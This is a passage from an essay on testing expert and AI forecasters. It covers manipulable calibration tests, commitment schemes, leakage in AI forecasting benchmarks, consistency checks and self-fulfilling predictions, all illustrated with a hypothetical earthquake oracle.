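Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995 that also helps explain why so many other tests have the same weakness. He treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the rainmaker over a fixed number of days. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan, which may involve chance. Each day the forecaster can announce the probability of rain under that plan, rounded to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 points, and if the game is long enough, chance variation adds at most another 5. So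 for every plan the rainmaker could choose, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error within 10 points.

The forecaster does not know the plan, but does not need to, because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It implies that if a player in a finite game has a good reply to each of the opponent's plans, including random ones, then that player also has a single random strategy that is good against all of them. This inference is normally a fallacy. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because both players have finitely many options and can randomize.

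Hart also shows that an uninformed forecaster can guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N in N³ days, which is 1,000 days for 10 percentage points or a million days (about 2,700 years) for one point. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and rounds them can need about as long. If he uses N different figures equally often, each needs roughly N² days before chance variation becomes small enough, or N³ days in total. A test that tried to catch uninformed forecasters by demanding a tiny error after a few years would therefore often fail the expert too.

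### Why harder tests fail as well

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a test even weaker than calibration. It only compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. An uninformed forecaster can pass it by saying 100% whenever his average forecast is below the share of rainy days so far, 0% whenever it is above, and 50% when they are equal. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, he says 50%, 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and so on. From the second day on, every forecast is completely wrong, yet his average forecast approaches 50%, which is also the long-run share of rainy days.

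This test is clearly too weak, and the natural response is to design a harder one. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no test based on forecasts and outcomes will work if it always accepts the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that may reject the truth occasionally, under these conditions:

- The test is very likely to accept a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are.
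- Its verdict on any day depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to then, and not on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance and can randomize.

If such a test accepts the truth with 95% probability, an uninformed forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. A test that can be passed this way is called manipulable. Neither more data nor a cleverer formula prevents this. Shmaya proved a similar result for every Borel test, a class that includes practically any rule a tester could write down for comparing predictions with outcomes.

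These proofs work because the test must accept the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knew how nature produced the outcomes could pass by announcing those probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know has a single random strategy that works however nature produces the outcomes. If the test rejected some possible truths, even an informed forecaster might have no way to pass in those cases, and the argument would fail.

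The tester could also try to make the test unpredictable. Drawing one at random from a known list isn't enough. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that the forecaster can still pass with high probability, calculated over both his random choice and the tester's. But he cannot prepare for every possible test at once, so he might fail one that he has no way of anticipating.

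### Asking for the whole theory in advance

The same 2009 paper describes a test that cannot be manipulated. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before the first day, stating the probability of rain after every possible history of wet and dry days. For 30 days, the theory must contain more than a billion probabilities.

In outline, the tester lists particular weather sequences, chosen so that every finite run of days is the start of at least one of them. She rejects a theory if the real weather matches a listed sequence for long enough but later departs from it. For each theory, she sets the required lengths so that, if the theory is true, the weather will almost certainly not match any listed sequence for long enough. Picking a theory at random doesn't protect an uninformed forecaster, because some stretch is long enough for her to reject nearly all the theories he might pick. If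 the weather matches a listed sequence for that long before departing from it, he will almost certainly fail.

Besides requiring a billion probabilities, the test offers only a weak guarantee. An uninformed forecaster would fail on some sequences, but those sequences may be very unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that such a forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they don't confidently recommend using the test. An oracle that gives only one forecast at a time could not take it.

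*On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) mentions two other ways around the earlier theorems. The tester can use a test that accepts only certain kinds of truth, or can rely on the forecaster having too little computing power to work out how to cheat. The first requires the tester to know something beforehand about how the outcomes arise, and the second requires knowing something about the forecaster's resources.

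### Comparing several forecasters

A tester with two or more forecasters can use their disagreements to test them. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test groups days by what all the forecasters said. On days when one says 70% and another says 40%, the share of rainy days cannot be close to both figures, so at least one forecaster will fail if there are enough such days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When one of the forecasters knows them, the processes under which an uninformed forecaster has any chance of passing form a set that is "small" in a technical sense, though not necessarily an improbable one.

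If neither of two forecasters is informed, comparing them shows only which one did better. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) ranks two forecasters by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the whole sequence of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. In its example, the chance of rain is always 50%, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five days out of ten, the ratio is already about 135 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, even though both are wrong. If one of the two does know the true probabilities, the test will very probably identify that forecaster within a fixed number of days, counting only those on which their forecasts clearly differ.

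Comparisons can also reward copying. In the earlier table of ten rain forecasts, the bold forecaster said 99% when it rained 80% of the time, and his average Brier penalty was 0.20. Anyone who heard those forecasts first could have replaced each 99% with 80% and each 1% with 20%, reducing the penalty to 0.16 without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart call this *Calibeating* (2022). They show that a forecaster can make such corrections as he goes along, stay calibrated, and be sure of beating the other's Brier score by the amount the other loses through poor calibration. To prevent this, the tester must ensure that neither forecaster sees the other's forecasts before making his own.

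### Contracts that uninformed forecasters refuse

The tester might offer a screening contract, which only an informed forecaster would accept, instead of judging the forecasts. Suppose she pays $1,000 for a theory but charges $10,000 if it fails a test that rejects the truth 1% of the time. An informed forecaster expects to make $900. If the test is manipulable, an uninformed one can expect almost as much. With the non-manipulable test, there are sequences on which he would almost certainly fail and lose $9,000. Olszewski and Sandroni show that he will refuse if he judges the contract by its worst case, but they admit that a less pessimistic forecaster might accept.

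Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, use a simpler contract and a different idea of expertise. The forecaster receives a payment, names an outcome that he claims will not happen, and pays a penalty if it does. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) had found that such contracts can't separate informed experts from uninformed ones. Whitmeyer and Zhang confirm that no contract can do so if experts cannot learn more. A contract that attracts every expert, whatever he believes, also attracts any charlatan, because the charlatan might hold the same beliefs.

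A contract can deter charlatans and still attract experts if the experts can learn more after accepting it. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good, with a 75% chance of succeeding in a trial, or bad, with a 25% chance. For $50, an expert can run a pilot study that correctly shows whether the drug is good 75% of the time. The contract pays $450, with a penalty of $1,000 if the outcome the forecaster names happens. A charlatan who thinks that success and failure are equally likely expects to lose $50, so he refuses. An expert with the same belief accepts, runs the study and names the outcome it makes less likely. That outcome has a 37.5% chance of happening, so the expert expects to make $25 after paying for the study. Experts who are already fairly confident about the trial's result can accept without running the study.

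However, Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if a contract is acceptable to every expert, some charlatans will accept it too. The city's inhabitants face a further problem because the oracle's owner would sign the contract, and he will gladly accept it if he wrongly believes that the oracle is near-perfect.

### Informed forecasters who hide what they know

A calibrated forecaster may also know a great deal and reveal only part of it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A less forthcoming forecaster says only 60% or 40%, and gives each forecast after a mix of wet and dry days. With the right mix, it rains on 60% of the days when he says 60% and on 40% of the days when he says 40%, so he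 is calibrated too. A third forecaster says 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one, and is not calibrated. Jain and Perchet prove more generally that, in the long run, calibration prevents forecasters from exaggerating what they know but lets them be as vague as they like, provided each forecast matches the average outcome on the days they give it.

Blurring can be profitable. Suppose the risk of an earthquake in the city is 10% on one day in 100 and zero on all other days, and the oracle knows which day is which. As before, leaving costs $1 billion, an earthquake with everyone at home costs $200 billion, and the inhabitants leave whenever the stated risk is at least 0.5%. If the oracle is truthful, they leave once every 100 days, which costs them $1 billion.

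Suppose the oracle's owner also owns the buses. He can have it announce a risk of 0.5% on 20 days out of 100, the dangerous day and 19 safe ones. Earthquakes will follow 0.5% of these announcements, so the oracle is perfectly calibrated, but the inhabitants leave 20 times as often and pay $20 billion. A hotel owner could instead have it announce 0.1% every day, which is also calibrated, and nobody would ever leave.

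Jain and Perchet prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts will, in the long run, do at least as well as if they had always taken the same action. People in the bus owner's city do no better than that. Their expected loss would also have been $20 billion (a 10% chance of losing $200 billion) if they had ignored the oracle and always stayed at home. The owner's knowledge helps him steer them. If he knew only the base rate, he could stay calibrated by announcing 0.1% every day, but he would sell no bus tickets.

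### An oracle that claims near-certainty

The uninformed forecaster passes the calibration test by switching between figures such as 60% and 70%, which an oracle that claims near-certainty cannot do. If the oracle may say only 0% or 100%, its two options are 100 points apart, and Foster and Hart's method guarantees only an average error of at most 50 points, which a forecaster can match by guessing.

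Suppose a tester asks questions for which yes and no are equally likely, given everything the guesser could know. Whatever strategy the guesser uses, including answering at random, the probability of getting n questions in a row right is 1/2ⁿ. For 20 questions, that is about one in a million.

This does not contradict the theorems, because a test that requires correct answers rejects some true forecasts. If the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, a forecaster who truthfully says 50% will fail. Such a test would be useless for weather services, which often have good reason to say 60%. The test is fair to an oracle that claims to be near-perfect, because that claim implies that the outcomes are nearly settled and that the oracle knows them. The tester can also let the oracle skip some questions, because a guesser who skips questions still has only an even chance on each one he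 answers.

But the oracle must not choose the questions. Otherwise it could pick ones it can answer from the base rate alone, like the forecaster who gives the same tiny earthquake risk every day. Someone else should choose questions that are hard for anyone without special knowledge, such as whether it will rain on days when the best ordinary forecasts say 50%. If the tester misjudges the difficulty and a guesser can get each question right 60% of the time, the guesser will get all 20 questions right about once in 27,000 attempts. With 30 questions, this falls to about once in 4.5 million.

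A record like this rules out ignorance, but the forecaster could still lie once. If an oracle answers 1,000 questions correctly and then lies about a coming earthquake, its error rate is only one in 1,001, so it still counts as near-perfect. In Jain and Perchet's model, the threat of losing credibility keeps forecasters calibrated because they care about their average payoff over an unlimited future. But an owner who can make a fortune from one evacuation may not care whether anyone believes the oracle afterwards.

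## Ways to check a forecaster without trusting it

A fraudster can produce a perfect record by guessing, as long as the people who receive his forecasts don't find out what he told the others. In a well-known example, a stockbroker writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a certain share will rise in the coming week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits his predictions the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row, and the broker offers to sell her the eleventh.

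### Forecasts that the listener never saw

How strongly the woman's ten correct letters favour a real oracle over a fraud depends on how many people a real oracle would have written to. If it would have written to 1,024 people, as the fraud did, all of them would now hold ten correct letters, whereas the fraud leaves only one such person. The letters then favour a real oracle by about 1,000 to 1, which matches the 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten such forecasts correctly. But if a real oracle would have written to just one person, exactly one person ends up with ten correct letters in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the letters don't help her decide which she is dealing with.

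She therefore needs to know how many forecasts other people received and what those forecasts were. Finding one other person who got a letter in the first week may be enough, because there is an even chance that it contradicts hers. If she can't find anyone, a longer record helps, provided she can put a limit on the number of letters. For each further correct forecast, the broker must start with twice as many people, and for 33 in a row he would need more people than there are on Earth. Computers make the limit much harder to set, because someone could run a billion guessing programs overnight, and one would probably be right 30 times in a row.

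Making a good forecaster look near-perfect takes much less concealment. An oracle that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 forecasts. If its owner leaves out nine of them, perhaps arguing that the questions were badly worded, the record has one error in 991 forecasts, or 99.9% accuracy. To rule this out, a listener has to know how many questions the oracle answered, and the rule for discarding questions must have been set before the outcomes were known.

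### Sealed forecasts

An owner may not want to publish each forecast in advance, because rivals could copy it or because people might react to it and change the outcome. A commitment lets him prove afterwards what the forecast was. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone can do the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that give the same string. The procedure has four steps:

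1. The owner writes down the forecast, such as "An earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike the city on 14 March", and adds a long random number that he keeps secret.
2. He calculates the hash of the two together and publishes it somewhere that other people date and preserve, such as a newspaper.
3. Later, he publishes the forecast and the secret number.
4. Anyone can now calculate the hash again and check that it matches the published one.

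The secret number is necessary because there are so few possible forecasts. Without it, a rival could hash the same sentence with each of the next 365 dates and see which result matched.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI forecasters built on this procedure. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade bets on future events. Before a deadline, every forecaster posts the hash of its probabilities on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single person can alter. After the deadline, the forecasters reveal their probabilities, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hashes and calculates the scores. The program takes the outcomes from a separate system that Polymarket also uses, so the organizers never handle them. Forecasters also can't copy each other, because they can't see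 a rival's probabilities before committing to their own.

The contest measures each forecaster's edge over the market, which is the market's Brier penalty minus the forecaster's. If the market says 60%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, so the edge is 0.12. One such result could easily be luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions the contest needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, with a 5% chance of seeing one where there is none. They assume that the outcomes are as uncertain as coin tosses and that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. Chance then moves the result of a single question up or down by about 0.15, and the average over n questions by about 0.15/√n. The true edge has to be about 2.5 times as large as this, which gives

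n ≈ 0.139 / edge²

An edge of 0.02 requires about 350 questions, or 50 rounds, and half that edge requires about 1,400 questions. A near-perfect oracle would beat an unsure market much sooner because its edge would be far larger, but beating the market doesn't establish that a forecaster is near-perfect.

A commitment fixes what the forecast was and when the owner made it. Many frauds don't depend on changing either.

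| Fraud | Does a commitment stop it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the forecast after the event | Yes | Someone else must date the hash |
| Changing the wording afterwards | Yes | Nothing |
| Copying a rival | Yes | Everyone must commit before anyone reveals |
| Sealing many forecasts and opening one | No | Count every unopened forecast as wrong |
| Competing under many names | No | Check who is behind each name |
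| Wording the forecast so vaguely that it fits anything | No | Seal the rule for judging it as well |
| Answering only easy questions | No | Let someone else choose the questions |

For example, the owner could publish 365 hashes on 1 January, one for an earthquake on each day of the year, and later reveal only the forecast that came true. The date and wording of that forecast would be genuine. In Foresight Arena, the program reads the outcomes only after the deadline for revealing forecasts. If the events are still undecided at the deadline, a forecaster can't wait to see which forecasts come true before choosing which to reveal.

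Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that nobody can selectively report a record on their system. This is true of any one forecaster's record, but a person can register as many forecasters as they have blockchain addresses. Although each forecaster can make only one commitment per round, one person could still repeat the stockbroker's fraud by entering 1,024 forecasters and showing a customer only the best.

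Sealing is useful mainly for building a record. The inhabitants need to hear the forecast itself on 5 March, because a hash that the owner opens on 15 March can't help them leave.

### Why tests on past events mislead

A live record takes years to build, so developers of AI forecasters often test them on events that have already happened, telling the system to use only information from before a certain date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such results are hard to trust because later information can leak into the test in many ways. For example, the system may have read the result of last year's election in its training data, so a correct answer may not show that it can forecast.

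Systems that search the web can also find the answer there. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Bridgewater on its own system, gives the example of predicting whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, using only information from before July of that year. A search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that states what happened, even if the search engine is set to exclude later articles. Websites often update old pages, so it can be hard to date a particular sentence. Alur and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. If these leaks are independent, a system that reads 20 results per question would encounter a leak on about 28% of questions. Many leaks won't reveal the answer, but a forecaster that is 99% accurate would look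 99.9% accurate if leaks corrected nine answers in a thousand.

Later information can also affect which questions people ask and which pages a search finds. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes several cases. One set of questions came from news articles that reported the outcomes, and before editing, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Another test kept only events for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, so it favoured easy questions. A third used a filter that had access to the answers, and it hid a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was correct.

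Wang and colleagues' own test poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The AI systems can search about 20 million news pages that an archive captured before that date, so those pages can't contain later information. They can also search the live web, but another AI system first reviews each page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds it if anything on it seems to date from after 1 July. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it was made to look more carefully at 3,087 pages, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through. Most of the improvement that the systems got from searching both sources can't have come from such leaks, because searching only the archive gave them about four-fifths of it.

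Live tests avoid leaks because nobody knows the outcome when the forecaster answers. However, their results arrive only after the events, and scores from different years cover different questions. Paleka and colleagues' other concern, that success in a test may not carry over to the forecasts people need, also applies to live tests. Alur and colleagues point out that ForecastBench, a widely used live test, includes questions about the ratings of professional chess players. A forecaster could do very well on those questions without knowing anything about earthquakes.

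### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. An early update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best AI system, GPT-4.5, had an average Brier penalty of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably closed the gap already.

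The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions, which becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlapped, and the institute thought the results fitted parity better than superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

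Good Judgment disputes the claim, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in spring 2026, on questions taken from prediction markets, superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI system 0.059. It also reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still was by April, after more questions had resolved. Some early leaders of a large field should be expected to fall back, because they are often partly lucky.

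The AI systems may also owe much of their success to other people's forecasts. ForecastBench can show them the current market price, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. A system that repeats the price will score as well as the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without this correction, if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly pick out about 26 of them as better. The two that came closest to beating the price were an AI system, Cassi, and the superforecasters' median forecast.

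Claims based on past events are easier to find. Alur and colleagues report that Bridgewater's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions. It did worse than the market on a harder set of 1,610 questions, which covered only 322 separate markets, each on five dates. Averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than either alone, so its forecasts contained information that the market's did not. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar tie on 400 past questions, with an adjusted score of 71.0 against 70.9 for superforecasters on a scale where 100 is perfect. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leaks or chance. Bridgewater's live test had only 64 questions, which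 by the formula above is enough to detect only an edge of about 0.05 or more.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first in the 287-question test by Wang and colleagues. Its average Brier penalty was 0.173, which corresponds to 58.4 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. On the 54 questions that also appeared on Polymarket, the leading systems did about as well as the market.

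| Test | Type | Questions | Best AI | Superforecasters | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions (Good Judgment) | Live | – | 0.059 | 0.039 | – |
| ForecastBench, 2024 questions (Alur and colleagues) | Past events | 498 | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| Heavily traded markets (Alur and colleagues) | Past events | 1,610 | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |
| Nine subjects, July 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | Past events | 287 | 0.173 | – | – |
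| Near-perfect oracle | – | any | 0.001 | – | – |

The rows use different questions, so they can't be compared with each other. But an oracle that always gives 0% or 100% and is wrong once in 1,000 forecasts would have an average penalty of 0.001. The lowest average penalty for any forecaster in the table is 39 times that, and GPT-6 Astra's is 173 times.

Some of this gap comes from questions whose outcomes were still open, but the systems also made avoidable mistakes. On 76 of the 287 questions, they did worse on average than if they had answered 50%, whether or not they could search. Wang and colleagues found that some had trusted rumours over newer official statements, and that others had applied a correct fact to the wrong case, such as by using the production schedule of a different coin. When every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, the systems repeated the error.

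An average score also can't show whether a system is near-perfect when it is most confident. People could ignore its other answers and act only on those it gives with 99.9% confidence. By the rule of three, checking that such answers are right 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 of them without an error, over ten times the 287 questions in the whole test. On that test, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average, and those of Claude Opus 5.5, which was almost as accurate, by 11. Part of this difference is chance, because each group of similar probabilities contains few questions, but an error of even one point is too large for a claim of 99.9%.

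### Finding errors before the event

The inhabitants have only nine days, so they can't wait for thousands of outcomes, but they can ask the oracle related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the first stage, since a team can't win the tournament without doing so. If it says 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and the inconsistency can be found before any match is played. Similarly, an oracle that gives a 60% chance of an earthquake on 14 March and a 50% chance of one during March has made a mistake.

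Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that each of 175 events would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but for 10.9% of the events the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers asked the same question in four different wordings, the answers differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Random variation explained less than a fifth of these large differences. By a similar measure, GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 58.8% of 51 cases.

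*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, and is willing to bet at those odds. A gambler could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The paper's actual measure prices bets with a logarithmic rule, and a forecaster fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting websites. Newer models may well do better.

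This standard is too lenient for a near-perfect oracle. Suppose it gives a 99.9% chance of an earthquake on 14 March and, when asked separately, a 1% chance that there will be none. The total is only 0.9 percentage points too high, which is about half the inconsistency that counts as a failure under the formula Paleka and colleagues use. But the two answers put the chance of no earthquake at one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the city with the winter march over the mountains would leave only at the lower figure.

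Inconsistencies in very good systems can be too rare for random checks to find. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on 200,000 positions in which turning or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after the board was turned or reflected in only 0.09% of cases. They then repeatedly modified positions to search for ones that the program evaluated inconsistently. When the program ran at a stronger setting, this search found up to nine times as many serious failures as random testing did. People who test a near-perfect oracle should also search for the questions most likely to produce inconsistent answers.

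Passing these checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing them is of error. Someone who answers 50% to everything never contradicts himself about opposites or rewordings. An oracle with a wrong map of the city's faults could give perfectly consistent probabilities for every day, week and district that are all far from the truth. Paleka and colleagues did find that more consistent AI systems tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for questions about two events together, where the probability of both should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second if the first happens. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier penalty on questions from forecasting websites. For simple opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from the news.

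Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy may disappear once developers start to aim for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answered related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. It did better on the checks used to adjust its answers, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large inconsistencies between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

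### What an interactive proof can certify

In an interactive proof, someone who knows a fact convinces a doubter by answering random challenges. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, are red and green. He holds them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. She can answer correctly every time if the balls differ in colour, but if they are identical she can only guess, with an even chance of being right. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the friend is almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

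Twenty correct forecasts of even-odds events would be just as hard to fake, but the tester has to wait for the events. The friend gets his answer at once because he already knows the random choices he made.

People can check long calculations in a similar way. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check someone else's answer, a person can multiply a random column of 0s and 1s by the second table, multiply the result by the first, and compare that with the original column multiplied by the claimed answer. This takes about three million steps and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. A wrong answer has at most about one chance in a million of passing twenty such tests, each with a new random column.

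More elaborate methods can prove that a particular program produced a particular output, even if its owner keeps the program secret. The oracle's owner could publish a commitment to the program and attach to each forecast a proof that this program calculated it from public seismometer readings. He could then no longer replace the oracle's answer with his own to sell bus tickets, or secretly alter the program after it had built up a good record. The proof wouldn't reveal a false alarm for 14 March that he had written into the program from the start, so someone the inhabitants trust would have to inspect the program.

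In the terms that Ord and colleagues use, such a proof rules out mistakes in the calculation, but the program's theory of the earth could still be inadequate or its model too narrow. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have proved every step of their arithmetic and would still have left out the lithium reaction. Suppose the theory behind the earthquake forecast has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model built on it a 99% chance, and the calculation a 99.9% chance of being free of mistakes. The whole argument then has about a 98.8% chance of being sound, and a flawless proof of the calculation raises this only to 98.9%.

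## Forecasts that change what they predict

Every check described so far compares a forecast with what later happened. This comparison is fair only if hearing the forecast didn't change the outcome. Earthquakes meet this condition, because what the inhabitants believe on 5 March can't affect whether the ground moves on the 14th. But the number of deaths depends on how many people leave, which depends on what they have heard.

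A forecast of deaths can be self-defeating if people hear it and act to prevent them. A forecast that a bank will collapse can be self-fulfilling, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Forecasts can change some natural events too. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) mentions a comet that people might destroy because an astronomer had predicted its return.

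The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses his argument and gives a modern example: if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it.

### An announcement that comes true after people hear it

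Two 1954 papers challenged Morgenstern's conclusion. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. All three accepted that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and asked whether a forecaster could allow for the change and still be right.

Let p be the probability that the forecaster announces, and R(p) the actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is true if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, R(p) can't be lower than p at p = 0 or higher than p at p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the actual probability jump, then R(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Simon's version of the proof uses a square with a diagonal line that marks where R(p) = p. Any unbroken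 curve that runs from the left side to the right and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

Suppose everyone in the city accepts that an earthquake is coming, and the oracle must announce the probability that it will kill more than 100 people. If the oracle announces 0%, or says nothing, nobody leaves and the actual probability is 90%. Each 10 points added to the announcement persuades enough people to leave that the actual probability falls by 8 points, so announcing p makes the actual probability R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Announcing 90% makes it 18%, and announcing 18% makes it about 76%. But announcing 50% makes it exactly 50%.

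Announcing a 100% risk would save the most lives, because it would reduce the risk to 10%, but the announcement would be false. The only true announcement is 50%. An oracle that makes it is calibrated, but can't be near-perfect if the inhabitants press it for a yes or no. The 1954 proofs show only that some probability can be announced truthfully, and that probability may be far from 0 or 1.

The forecaster also has to know R, which includes knowing how far people will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the inhabitants respond only half as strongly, R(p) becomes 0.9 − 0.4p and the true announcement is about 64%. An oracle that still announced 50% would be 20 points too low, since the probability would then be 70%. Because a good track record makes people believe an oracle more, the right announcement changes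 as the record grows. Forecasts of harm that came true when nobody was listening are therefore poor evidence of how accurate forecasts will be when a whole city acts on them.

### When no announcement comes true

The proofs fail if the response to a forecast jumps. Scriven's example is an election in which some of a candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as a forecast says he will win. Suppose he would get 54% of the vote if voters expected him to lose, and 48% if they expected him to win. Those are the only two possible results, and forecasting either one produces the other, so no forecast of his share can come true. Scriven thought such jumps plausible at 50%, because the predicted winner changes there.

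It isn't clear how often this happens. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 proofs have survived several attacks on their logic, but that some critics think they hardly ever apply because people's reactions are so rarely continuous. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

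The clearest failure is a yes-or-no forecast announced to someone resolved to do the opposite. If the oracle tells a man whether he will turn his head left or right, he turns it the other way. Scriven called such people contrapredictive. They care more about proving the predictor wrong than about what they would gain by choosing one option over another. He thought this was common in cards, business, love and war.

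Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret may not solve the problem. Suppose the man knows all the information that the predictor is using and has time to work out what follows from it. If it implies that he will turn left, he can work this out too, and he will turn right. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Reversing the first answer doesn't help the predictor, because the man can duplicate the reversal. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if every choice has a cause that people can identify afterwards.

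Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the man can both have enough computing power, at the same time, to work through each other's calculations. The predictor must do this to predict the man, and the man must do it to defy the prediction. If the predictor can compute more, it finishes but the man doesn't, so he never learns what to defy. If the man can compute more, the predictor doesn't finish and has to guess. For every predictor there may be someone who can escape it, but it doesn't follow that any one person could escape every predictor.

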